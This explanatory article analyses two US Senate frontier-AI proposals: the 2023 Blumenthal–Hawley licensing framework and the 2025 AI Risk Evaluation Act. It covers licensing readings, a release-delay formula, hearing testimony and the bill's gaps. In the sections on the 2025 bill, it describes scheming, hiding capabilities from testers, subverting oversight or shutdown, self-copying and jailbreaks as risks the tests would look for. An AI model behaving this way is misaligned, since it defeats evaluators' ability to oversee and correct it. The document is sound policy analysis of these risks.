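# The Blumenthal–Hawley AI framework of 2023 and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025: would either have delayed frontier AI?

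## What are the two proposals, and what would count as a delay?

The Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 are proposals for federal oversight of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Both come from US senators Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut) and Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri), and neither proposal is law.

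Senators Blumenthal and Hawley announced the first proposal (the 2023 framework) on September 8, 2023. At the time, they led the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, with Blumenthal as chair and Hawley as ranking member (the senior member from the minority party), according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington. The framework is a single page published by the Office of Senator Blumenthal, and its first item is a licensing regime for AI developers under an independent oversight body. The senators introduced the second proposal, S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (the 2025 bill), on September 29, 2025. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy and bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they take part, but it would not require a licence.

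Neither document lists slowing AI down as a purpose. When introducing the 2025 bill, Hawley said that testing would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). Any delay would therefore be a side effect of the rules, and would depend on details such as when a review starts and what happens if a model does badly in it.

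### From framework to law

The 2023 framework is a statement of what Blumenthal and Hawley wanted a law to do. It has no legal force, and it lacks the definitions, penalties and starting dates that an agency or a court would need to apply it. Blumenthal told a reporter in 2023 that he hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of that year. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted press reports that the framework would form the basis of a bill. The bill the two senators introduced in 2025 has a different design.

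Legislators sometimes follow a framework with a discussion draft, which is proposed statutory wording circulated for comment before a bill is introduced. The SAFE AI Act, a House proposal, went through both stages. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline and asked for feedback on November 19, 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They had a discussion draft by December 4, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared it with two competing proposals.

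A bill is a text that a member of Congress has formally introduced. It gets a number and goes to a committee, and most of the difficulty lies after that point. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) sets out the usual steps:

1. The committee's chair decides whether to take the bill up at all. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue.
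2. The committee may hold a hearing. If it wants to recommend the bill, it holds a markup, a meeting at which members vote on amendments and then, by majority, on sending the bill to the full chamber.
3. The bill needs time on the floor. In the Senate it can come up at once if no senator objects. Otherwise its supporters generally need three-fifths of the chamber, usually 60 votes, to end debate and reach a final vote, which takes only a simple majority.
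4. The other chamber has to pass the same text.
5. The President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto, and rarely do.

A single senator has the most leverage at the third step. According to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner in the fall of 2026, while the Senate passed two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency.

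The 2025 bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it. A year later they were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, and the Speaker of the House had signalled that his chamber would not act on AI before a recess lasting past the November election. A bill lapses at the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced, so if this one has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the senators would have to introduce it again.

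Even after enactment, an agency would need time to hire staff and write procedures. The 2025 bill gives the Department of Energy 90 days to establish its program. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. Asking whether either proposal would have delayed frontier AI therefore means assuming that Congress had passed it and that a working office was administering it.

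### The life of a frontier model

A developer starts work on a frontier model by deciding roughly how large to make it and securing chips, data center space and electricity. A government can intervene at this stage by restricting who may buy advanced chips, as export controls do, or by requiring companies to report large purchases.

The developer next carries out the training run, the computation that builds the model from data. The run produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model and are enough to run it. Because developers can count or estimate the operations a run uses, lawmakers can set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The 2025 bill sets its threshold at more than 10^26 operations. A government could require developers to notify it of a run that will cross such a threshold, or forbid them to start the run without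 permission.

After the main training run, the developer trains the model further to refine it for particular kinds of work, a stage often called post-training. Progress in AI capabilities increasingly comes from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news report on that year's International AI Safety Report. This makes it hard for a regulator to define when a model is finished. The version that government testers examine in March may differ from the one that customers get in May, and a rule has to settle whether the later version needs a new review.

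Companies can use a model internally long before the public hears of it. Staff may use it to write code or run experiments, including experiments aimed at building its successor. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all appear to have had a period of internal use before release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). A company may also use a model only internally and never release it. Internal versions often have fewer safeguards than public ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and systems that can launch training runs. A government could require a review before internal use starts, but it would first need a way to know that the model exists.

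The next step is testing for dangerous abilities or behavior, which in practice overlaps with further training and internal use, since a developer can test an early version, change the model and test it again.

Release means giving anyone outside the developer access to the model, whether through a website, a paid API or published weights. It is the easiest stage for a government to police because it happens in public. It is also the last stage at which a rule can delay a model. An authority can order a company to shut down a service after launch, but nobody can recall weights once they are published.

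Legal texts often call release "deployment". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their own models, found that in most cases the term "deploy" could cover more than public release, and that some definitions expressly include internal use. The 2025 bill defines it narrowly, as providing access outside the developer's custody. The SAFE AI Act draft would have government evaluators test models before internal or external deployment. Two rules that both require "testing before deployment" could therefore take effect months apart in the life of the same model.

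### Licence, registration and evaluation

A licence is permission that a person must have to do something lawfully, and that an authority can refuse or withdraw. It has to specify the activity it covers, because requiring a licence to train a model can prevent a training run from starting, whereas requiring one only for release does not restrict training. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of the bills that Hashim and colleagues discuss, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

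Registration requires a developer to give information to an authority. The developer can carry on once it has filed the form. Registration alone does not give an official the power to refuse permission, even if the official objects to what the form contains.

Pre-release evaluation tests a finished or nearly finished model for dangerous abilities or behavior. The consequences of a bad result depend entirely on the rule governing the test, which may require the developer to fix the problem or publish the result, or may require nothing.

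Only licensing inherently gives an agency the power to refuse permission, but a rule can delay a release without that power. If a developer must wait for an evaluation to end before releasing a model, the wait alone can delay the release, even if no official can block the model whatever the tests find. An agency that grants every licence within a week, on the other hand, may delay nobody. A proposal's label is therefore a poor guide to its effect on timing, especially because lawmakers combine licensing, registration and testing. The 2023 framework uses both "register" and "licensing", and makes the licence conditional on the developer having, among other things, a program of testing before deployment. The 2025 bill ties the right to release to participation in a testing program.

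### Measuring added delay

Added delay is the time by which a rule moves an event later than the developer would otherwise have chosen. For a release it can be calculated from four quantities, with all days counted from one starting point, such as the end of the main training run:

- *s* is the day on which the review starts;
- *t* is the number of days it lasts;
- *m* is the number of days the developer then needs for fixes that the review has made necessary;
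- *r* is the day on which the developer would have released the model without the rule.

The review ends on day *s* + *t*, and the model is clear for release on day *s* + *t* + *m*. If that day falls after *r*, the difference is the delay. If it falls before *r*, the delay is zero, since the developer was not going to release any sooner anyway. In one line:

added delay = max(0, *s* + *t* + *m* − *r*)

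The length of any delay depends heavily on the day the review starts. In an invented example, a developer plans to release its model 90 days after the main training run ends, and the review always lasts 45 days.

| Case | *s* | *t* | *m* | *r* | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review runs alongside the company's own testing, no fixes needed | 20 | 45 | 0 | 90 | 0 days |
| Same review, 40 days of fixes | 20 | 45 | 40 | 90 | 15 days |
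| Review starts only when the company is ready to release, no fixes | 90 | 45 | 0 | 90 | 45 days |
| Same late review, 40 days of fixes | 90 | 45 | 40 | 90 | 85 days |

A review that runs alongside the company's own testing may not delay release at all, while an identical review that starts only after the company finishes delays it by the review's full length. So the length of a review, the figure officials and companies are most likely to disclose, is not enough to determine the delay. The formula also covers refusal. If the authority will not clear a model until the developer solves a problem the developer cannot solve, *m* has no end and the model is never released.

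*r* is the hard quantity to estimate because it describes something that did not happen. Companies rarely publish their intended release dates, and they postpone launches for their own reasons, such as a shortage of computing capacity or a fault their staff found. If a developer would have spent three weeks repairing that fault anyway, the government did not cause those three weeks of delay.

*r* also depends on the choice of baseline. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Such a law might add little compared with that practice, but it could add a good deal compared with a world in which companies release whatever they like whenever they like. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they answer different questions, so an estimate is hard to use unless it specifies its baseline.

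The formula also applies to training. Let *r* be the day the developer would have started the run, *s* the day an authority begins to examine its application, and *m* the time the developer needs to meet any conditions. A developer that applies while it is still waiting for its chips may again lose no time.

### Later training, later release and slower progress

People who say a rule would "slow AI down" may mean that training runs would start or finish later, that the public would get models later, or that the capabilities of the best models would grow more slowly. A rule could cause one of these without the others.

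A hypothetical developer completes a new generation of its model every 180 days, each building on the last. If a rule holds back every release by 30 days but work inside the company continues as before, the public gets every generation 30 days late and the pace of development does not change. If the rule instead holds back the start of every training run by 30 days, and the developer can do nothing useful in the meantime, each generation takes 210 days. The developer then progresses at 180/210, or about 86 percent, of its previous rate, and is 300 days behind by the tenth generation.

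Real cases would lie somewhere in between. A developer waiting for permission to train can plan the next run or improve an existing model through further training, so a delay to training may delay capabilities by less. Holding back a release can slow later work by cutting off user feedback and the revenue that pays for chips, but this effect is smaller if the company can get much of the model's value by using it in-house. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that today's decisions about internal use determine the capabilities of future public systems. If so, a rule that restricts only release would leave the main source of progress untouched. *AI Behind Closed Doors* suggests that companies may increasingly choose to reduce outside access for competitive gain, in which case the public could see fewer new models while the best ones improved as fast as before.

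Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act draft the first bill to tackle the pace of AI development directly. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in the autumn of 2026), which tests frontier models, require companies to set and follow limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing them.

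## What did the 2023 framework propose?

Blumenthal and Hawley set out the 2023 framework's licence for AI developers in one five-sentence paragraph of the document published by Senator Blumenthal's office. The other four parts don't explain how the licence would work, so understanding it depends largely on the wording of that paragraph.

### The licensing paragraph

The framework would have required two groups of companies to "register with an independent oversight body". The first group develops "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, which was OpenAI's latest model when the senators began their hearings. The second develops models for "high-risk situations", such as facial recognition. The first category depends on what a model can do, regardless of its use, while the second depends on how people use it. A facial recognition model may be small and cheap to build, so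 the framework was not limited to frontier models.

To hold a licence under the framework, a developer would have to register information about its models and maintain four programs. The framework does not define these programs, but their ordinary meanings are clear enough. Risk management means working out what could go wrong with a model and reducing the danger. Pre-deployment testing is another name for pre-release evaluation. Data governance covers where the training data comes from and how the company handles it. Adverse incident reporting means telling the authority when a system fails or causes harm.

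The licence depends on having these programs. A developer with a thorough testing program would meet this condition even if one of its models did badly in the tests, unless Congress added a rule about results.

The oversight body could audit "companies seeking licenses", which implies that companies would apply and someone would review their applications. It would also work with other enforcers, and the senators suggested "considering" whether to give state attorneys general concurrent authority, which would let a state bring a case without waiting for the federal body. Both senators are former attorneys general, and Blumenthal told a hearing on September 12, 2023 that they had a deep affection for the enforcement powers of those offices, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025).

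The oversight body would monitor and report on technical developments and economic effects such as job losses. Its staff would work under strong conflict-of-interest rules, to limit capture (an agency coming to serve the industry it oversees) and the "revolving door" of people moving between the agency and the companies.

### The other four parts

The second part of the framework covers liability. The oversight body and private individuals could sue AI companies for breaches of privacy, civil rights violations and other harms. Congress would clarify that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI companies. Congress would also directly prohibit some harms, including sexual deepfakes of real people and election interference.

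The national security part calls for export controls and sanctions to limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries. The transparency part would require developers to disclose essential facts about a model's training data, accuracy, limitations and safety, give independent researchers access to data, and watermark deepfakes or label them by other technical means. The oversight body would keep a public database of models and incidents. The consumer part would give people control over their personal data, as well as notice and a right to human review when a company uses AI to make important decisions about them. It would also set strict limits on generative AI involving children.

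Most of this has little effect on when a model is released. The export part may be an exception, because publishing model weights for anyone to download also transfers them to China. The senators did not address that case.

### What the text leaves open

The heading of the first part mentions a "licensing regime", but the sentence that creates the duty only requires companies to register. The framework never explicitly forbids developing or releasing a model without a licence. Readers have to infer this prohibition from the heading and a later mention of companies that seek licences.

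The framework also does not specify when a company would need the licence. The phrase "companies developing" models could mean that a company needs one before it starts training. The condition about pre-deployment testing suggests that a company might need one only to release the model, but it shows only that testing comes before release.

The framework sets no standard that a testing program or a model has to meet, no deadline for the oversight body's decision, and no penalty for operating without a licence, although the liability part provides for enforcement when a model does harm. In the delay formula, the missing deadline leaves *t*, the length of the review, without a limit, and the missing standard leaves *m*, the time for required fixes, undefined. The framework would be consistent with a law that approved every application automatically after 30 days or one that allowed an application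 to go undecided for two years.

CSET's response to the framework also said that to license AI firms appropriately, the government would first have to define the elements of safety, responsibility and harm that it wants them to address before release. Because the framework left out so much, one can calculate the delay only for a particular law that Congress might have written from it.

### Three readings: registration, company licence, model approval

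Three such laws are worth keeping apart.

| | Reading A: registration | Reading B: licence for the company | Reading C: approval of each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer does | Files information about itself and its models | Applies for a licence and shows that it maintains the four programs | Applies for each new model and submits evidence about it |
| What the authority can refuse | Nothing | Permission for the company to do covered work | Permission for that model |
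| When the developer may have to wait | Only while it completes the filing | At the first application, and again if the licence lapses or the authority withdraws it | With every new model |
| Wording that supports it | "register with an independent oversight body" | "companies seeking licenses" | "pre-deployment testing", and the use of a named model, GPT-4, as the example |

Summaries of the framework in 2023 split along these lines. The law firm Akin Gump described a duty to register in *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). A local television report, News 12's *Sens. Blumenthal, Hawley work on bill to protect public* (2023), said AI companies would apply for licensing and attributed that account to Blumenthal. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the idea, came closer to describing approval of models. Its *Strengths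 of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* endorsed "issuing licenses for advanced general-purpose AI models like GPT-4".

Reading B fits the text best. The four programs belong to developers, the audits cover companies, and the Senate Judiciary Committee recorded Blumenthal speaking on September 12 of "a licensing regime for companies that are engaged in high-risk AI development". The text doesn't rule out the other readings, though. A committee drafting the bill could have changed the scheme to registration by deleting a few words, or to model approval by making the testing condition apply to results.

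Under readings B and C, officials could license a company or approve a model at either the training stage or the release stage.

### What the witnesses of 2023 meant by licensing

Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee held two AI hearings before the framework came out and a third within a week afterward. Most of the witnesses accepted some form of licensing, but they meant quite different things by it.

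On May 16, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the idea its most explicit support from industry. At the session (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*, a rush transcript), Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence and asked whether AI tools should need one too. Altman agreed, and accepted that an agency should be able to revoke the licence. When Senator John Kennedy asked for concrete rules, Altman proposed an agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, a set of tests that a model must pass before deployment (for example, whether it can copy itself and escape into the wild), and independent audits. His proposal combined a company licence with approval of each model, and in his opening statement he applied licensing and testing to both "development and release".

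Altman narrowed the idea in two ways under questioning. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted the licence for the much more powerful systems he expected later, not for what the models of 2023 could do. He also told Senator Jon Ossoff that the rules should not hold back small companies, individual researchers or open-source projects. He thought a threshold based on the amount of computation that goes into a model would be easiest, but he preferred one based on abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. GPT-4 might well not have needed a licence by that account, although the senators had used it as an example of a model that needs one.

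The other two witnesses in May disagreed about how to regulate AI. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and doubted that it needed a new agency. When pressed on whether AI tools should require a licence, she said that some potentially should. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out for drugs. The developer would have to make the case that a system's benefits outweigh its harms before it reached something like a hundred million people. His proposal is reading C, applied only to wide release.

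On July 25 the subcommittee heard from three people who were more worried about catastrophic risks (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the Université de Montréal, called for licences for people and organizations, with standard duties to evaluate and reduce potential harm and to allow independent audits. This is a company licence extended to individuals, though Bengio also wanted restrictions on systems that carry unacceptable risk. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, supported licensing, third-party testing and a national agency, but put more weight on recalls. If a system broke certain rules, for example by helping terrorists build biological weapons, its developer would have to withdraw it from the market until they could show that the violation would not happen again.

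Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wanted new models to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before any public release, including tests by outside parties and by national security experts in government. He had no preference between a new agency and an existing one, provided it acted fast, because he thought serious biological risks could arrive by 2025 or 2026. A developer that cannot release a model until it passes such tests in effect needs approval, so Amodei's proposal belongs with reading C, even though he did not use the word "license" as Bengio and Altman did. At the same hearing, Blumenthal spoke of an oversight body "doing licensing and registration", which suggests that he did not see licensing and registration as alternatives.

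By September 12 the witnesses could respond to the framework's text. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, praised it and called licensing "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios", though not sufficient for every problem. He compared it to a driver's licence, but a driver's licence lets its holder drive any car, and the system he described was stricter. A company could not make "the model or the application available" until it had met the licensing requirements, which implies a check on each product. Smith placed this check before release and did not mention training. He also thought that one agency could not do everything and that the FDA would still have to judge AI in medicine.

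William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, was more guarded, accepting that AI services in high-risk sectors could face enhanced licensing and certification requirements "when necessary". Like IBM's preferred approach, this would apply to particular uses of AI, not to general-purpose models themselves. Dally dismissed uncontrollable general AI as science fiction and warned that no country controls a chokepoint in AI development, so other countries would continue with or without American parts.

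Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, argued that audits, assessments and certifications are necessary "half measures" which companies turn into box-checking. He wanted lawmakers to regulate how AI systems are designed, impose duties of loyalty and care, and prohibit some practices, including emotion recognition and social scoring. He did not mention licences in his opening statement, but the framework's licence is open to his criticism because it depends on maintaining four programs, which a company can do on paper.

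### The argument over licensing

Markus Anderljung and colleagues set out the main scholarly case in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), published between the May and September hearings. They argued that ordinary regulation is a poor fit for frontier models for three reasons: dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably stop a released model from doing harm, and the abilities spread quickly through copying, theft or open publication. If they are right, punishing companies after an accident comes too late, and governments have to act earlier in a model's life. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to show officials what developers are doing, and ways to make developers comply. Among these, they discussed requiring a licence to release a frontier model widely, and potentially to develop one. In their proposal, registration would inform officials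 and licensing would help enforce compliance, whereas the framework combines the two.

In a later paper, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Neel Guha and colleagues examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They argued that such proposals often do not match the harm that prompted them, and that making a rule concrete exposes conflicts between the goals it serves. The framework's scope illustrates the difficulty, because it would have applied one licence with the same four conditions to both facial recognition and frontier models. Lawmakers worry about wrongful arrests based on facial recognition and biological weapons made with the help of frontier models, and it is not obvious that one licence suits both.

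Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined the comparison with drugs in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They studied approval regulation, in which a developer must carry out certain experiments and the government's permission depends at least partly on the results. They found that frontier AI fits this approach badly in several ways. The product is hard to define, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the worst harms. Risks can spread from one system or user to others, and many parties help build and adapt a model. Their criticism applies fully to reading C but much less to registration.

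Witnesses and senators at the hearings had already worried that large companies would capture a regulator. In May, Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and he suggested simply letting people sue AI companies. Marcus added that costly rules could shut out small competitors while changing little else. The usual reply is to exempt smaller developers, as Altman proposed. The framework contains no such exemption, but it does include conflict-of-interest rules and private lawsuits, which Blumenthal had recommended in July as a check on captured agencies. These measures are only partly convincing, because conflict-of-interest rules restrain officials but don't reduce the cost of compliance. Ethics rules also wouldn't fix a shortage of expertise. Blumenthal warned in May that companies would easily outmaneuver a new agency without scientific staff. Russell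 told the July hearing that roughly $10 billion a month was going into start-ups working on general AI, about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation by his estimate.

Licensing is also difficult to apply to developers who publish their model weights. Once others have the weights, the developer can no longer monitor the model's use, change it or cut off access, so a licensing rule that assumed continuing control could amount to a ban on open publication. Dally's point about foreign developers applies here too, because an American licence does not bind them. At the July hearing, however, Bengio and Amodei both argued that this loss of control is the reason to examine a powerful model before its weights are released. Amodei added that smaller open models, and those already published at the time, posed limited risks. If they are right, their argument supports requiring approval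 for the particular model more than licensing the company, since a licensed company could still publish a dangerous model. Neither witness's argument resolves the problem of foreign developers, though Bengio wanted international safety rules that included China.

The lack of agreed tests seems to deserve the most weight, because a licence to release a model is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. Amodei, who wanted mandatory tests, told the senators that the science of testing was in its infancy and that without good measurement the system would be "a rubber stamp". Officials without a reliable test might also refuse safe models. Amodei proposed building a process that could incorporate new knowledge, as aviation regulators did while engineers learned why planes crash. Carpenter and Ezell likewise thought that better evaluations, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, could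 ease some of the problems they identified.

A company licence partly avoids the difficulty, because an official can confirm that a developer has a testing program without deciding which score makes a model safe. But Hartzog's complaint about box-checking applies most strongly to this kind of licence. Drafters of a bill would have had to choose between checking procedures, which is feasible but may achieve little, and judging models, which could stop a dangerous release but needs tests that did not exist in 2023.

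### The bill that did not follow

Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of 2023. Kennedy, who sat on the same subcommittee, said at the September hearing that the Senate was not nearly ready to write a well-designed bill and would more likely take "baby steps".

Kennedy's forecast was closer. Parts of the framework already had their own bills. Before the July hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley had introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which covers part of the liability section. On the day of the September hearing, Hawley joined Senator Amy Klobuchar and others in introducing a bill to ban deceptive AI-generated content in elections. The licence never became a bill. When the policy database AGORA collected a copy of the framework in September 2024, AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), it was still listed as "proposed" and had the same one-page text.

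The bill that Blumenthal and Hawley introduced in September 2025 proposes a risk evaluation program instead of the licence. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that developers would have to take part before anyone could use their advanced models in interstate or foreign commerce.

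## What would the 2025 bill require?

The 2025 bill has five short sections, and only section 4 puts duties on developers. As introduced in the U.S. Senate, the bill requires a company that develops an "advanced artificial intelligence system" (one above the compute threshold) to participate in the Energy Department's testing program, which section 5 sets up. The company must also give the Secretary of Energy, on request, the materials and information the program needs.

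The Secretary may request the system's code, its training data, its model weights, its "interface engine or other implementation", and details of its training and architecture. ("Interface engine" may be a slip for "inference engine", the software that runs a trained model.) Developers guard most of these closely, especially the weights. But a request has to be for something "necessary to carry out the program", and officials who could test the system on the company's own servers might never need a copy of the weights. A developer that thought a request went too far would have trouble contesting it, though, because the bill provides no appeal.

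### The release ban and the fine

Section 4 also bars anyone from releasing an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce unless they comply with both duties. The ban covers selling a model, offering it online and publishing its weights, but not using it internally.

The condition concerns the developer's conduct, so a model's test results don't affect whether its developer may release it. A company that met every request could lawfully release a model that had done terribly in the tests. But if a company withheld one model's training data, it would apparently lose the right to release any other advanced model, even one the department had tested and found harmless.

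A developer can also break the law without releasing anything. Refusing to take part is itself a violation, and the bill defines developers to include people who are only taking steps to start a training run.

The penalty for either violation is a fine of at least $1,000,000 for each day that it lasts. Shortly after the senators introduced the bill, Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* judged that this would hurt even the largest companies in the sector. Their revenue has since grown enormously. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Over the 92 days of the quarter, that comes to:

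$17 billion ÷ 92 ≈ $185 million a day

$1 million ÷ $185 million ≈ 0.5 percent

A year earlier, when the senators introduced the bill, the same fine would have been about 6.6 percent of Anthropic's daily revenue. The bill does not raise the minimum fine as companies grow.

A company tempted to ignore the ban would weigh the fine against the sales the new model adds, rather than against its total revenue. On the 2026 figures, a model that raised Anthropic's revenue by one percent would bring in about $1.85 million a day, which is more than the minimum fine of $1 million a day. But the bill sets no maximum, and it doesn't specify who would choose the amount or on what grounds. A large company would also have other reasons to avoid openly breaking a federal law, such as the risk to its government contracts.

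### What the tests would look for

The program would test advanced systems to collect data on how likely each one is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". Testing would have to include red teams (testers who play the attacker) with expertise comparable to sophisticated malicious actors. Their methods must match or exceed the jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) that the department expects people to try in the real world. Where feasible, the program would also arrange assessments by independent outsiders and "blind model evaluations". The bill doesn't define that phrase, but it normally means that the testers don't know whose model they are examining.

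Adverse incidents include loss of control, scheming, threats to critical infrastructure, and the risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group will turn a system into a weapon. They also include "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". An attempt at any of these counts too. Some of these are much easier to test for than others. A red team can find out whether a model will help an attacker break into a power company's network. It is hard to see how a test of an unreleased model could measure its effect on the labor market, because that effect depends on how many employers buy the model and what they do with it.

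The definition of loss of control is very wide. It covers any scenario in which a system does one of the following:

- acts contrary to its instructions or programming;
- departs from rules that its designers or operators have set;
- changes its operational rules or safety constraints without authorization;
- goes beyond the scope that people intended for it;
- pursues goals other than the intended ones;
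- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that is harmful to humanity.

Only the last item mentions harm. Read literally, the definition of a loss-of-control scenario covers both a chatbot that answers in English after its operator has told it to use French and an agent that breaks into another company's computers on its own initiative. Every model would produce some incidents like the first, so an overall likelihood would mean little until the department graded incidents by severity. The bill doesn't require the department to do that, although nothing would prevent it.

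The bill defines scheming as "behavior by an AI system to deceive human designers or operators", such as hiding its true capabilities and objectives or attempting to subvert oversight or shutdown. Scheming is hard to test for, because a model that can recognize a test and hide its abilities would also make its other results look better than they should. Examiners who have the weights can partly address this by training the model further and seeing whether the missing abilities appear. This seems to be the best technical argument for letting the department request weights, since a model can more easily hide its abilities from examiners who can only question it.

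An AI counts as "artificial superintelligence" under the bill if it has all three of the characteristics below, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

1. It can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
3. It can potentially change or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control.

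The 2025 bill sets a lower bar for superintelligence than the word usually implies. *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, a press release from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office about a different bill, quotes a supporter who described superintelligence as AI that would "drastically exceed" human abilities "along all dimensions". Under the 2025 bill, a system that merely matched people at most tasks would meet the second condition, and the words "potentially" and "plausibly" also make the third fairly easy to meet.

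A finding that a system met this definition would not stop its release. The program would help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence or escape human control. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, officials would have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Nationalization would mean government ownership of AI companies or their models. This clause, which Biometric Update called perhaps the bill's most controversial, only requires officials to write proposals. Congress would have to pass another law before anyone could carry them out.

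### From a temporary program to permanent rules

The stated purpose of the program is to give Congress the "empirical data, lessons, and insights" it needs to oversee AI. The deadlines follow from that purpose:

| Time after enactment | What happens |
|---|---|
| Within 90 days | The Energy Department establishes the program |
| Within 360 days | The Secretary sends Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight |
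| At least once a year while the program lasts | The Secretary updates the plan with new data and sends it to Congress again |
| 7 years | The program ends, unless Congress renews it |

If the department used its full 90 days to set up the program, it would have about nine months of testing to draw on for the first plan, which is not much given what the plan must contain. The plan must summarize the test results, including any signs that models can copy themselves or automate AI development, and outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically and continuously. It must also propose rules that would stay effective as developers get more ability from the same amount of computation, and suggest any new office, agency or funding that a permanent regime would need.

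This plan would include the licensing idea from 2023. The Secretary "shall" recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and oversight structures, all based on the test data. Read literally, the bill wouldn't let the Secretary send Congress a plan without licensing, although an official who opposed the idea could presumably recommend a very light version. Congress could ignore the recommendation. The bill postpones the decision about licensing until there is evidence to base it on, which at least addresses the complaint that nobody in 2023 had reliable tests.

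### Gaps in the text

The bill contains no safety criteria, and no official clears or approves anything under it. Early press reports credited the department with more power than the bill gives it. Nextgov wrote that a developer could not release a model until it met the bill's "safety criteria", and that the daily fine applied to tools operating without "government clearance". Reason (2025) wrote that developers would submit information about their models "for testing and approval".

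Suppose the testers found that a model could guide a terrorist group through an attack on the power grid. The program would have to give the developer a formal report identifying the risks and safety measures, and develop recommended containment and mitigation measures. The developer could still release the model the next morning, because the 2025 bill sets no standard that a model must meet and gives the Secretary no power to reject one that does badly. Officials might pressure the company or find another law to use.

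The bill is also vague about what it means to "participate". Under Section 5, the program must *offer* testing, and people can normally decline an offer, but under Section 4, developers *shall* participate. The wording allows two readings. A developer might comply by enrolling and answering requests for information, while remaining free to decline the tests, or it might have to submit each model for testing. The sponsors probably intended the second, since Hawley promised that the bill would "guarantee common-sense testing".

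Under the second reading, how long the department can take matters a great deal, and the bill sets no limit. It also does not provide for a certificate of compliance. The formal report describes a model's risks and might arrive months after the company sent its files, so its lawyers would have to decide for themselves whether the company had already complied. A cautious company would probably wait for a letter from the department, while a bolder one might release its model as soon as it had answered the last request.

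The bill gives the department 90 days to create the program but sets no separate starting date for the duties in section 4. Federal laws normally take effect on enactment, so for up to three months developers would have to participate in a program that might not exist yet. A strict reading would bar them from releasing anything during that time. Congress would more likely fix this in committee, or the department would not enforce the duties, than let the problem halt the industry. A similar problem arises after seven years, when the program ends but section 4 stays in force.

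The bill also provides no money, as Coyle (2025) pointed out in *Review* within weeks of its introduction. The Energy Department would have to recruit testers and secure its copies of the weights out of its existing budget. A staff shortage would hinder testing models more than enrolling developers, so the department could end up reading company documents instead of testing models.

Finally, the bill would not require anyone to publish the results, though the Secretary could publish unclassified findings. Blumenthal promised in a press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office that the program would provide the public with information, but the bill provides for classified testing, reports to developers and plans for Congress.

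### What the Energy Department can already test

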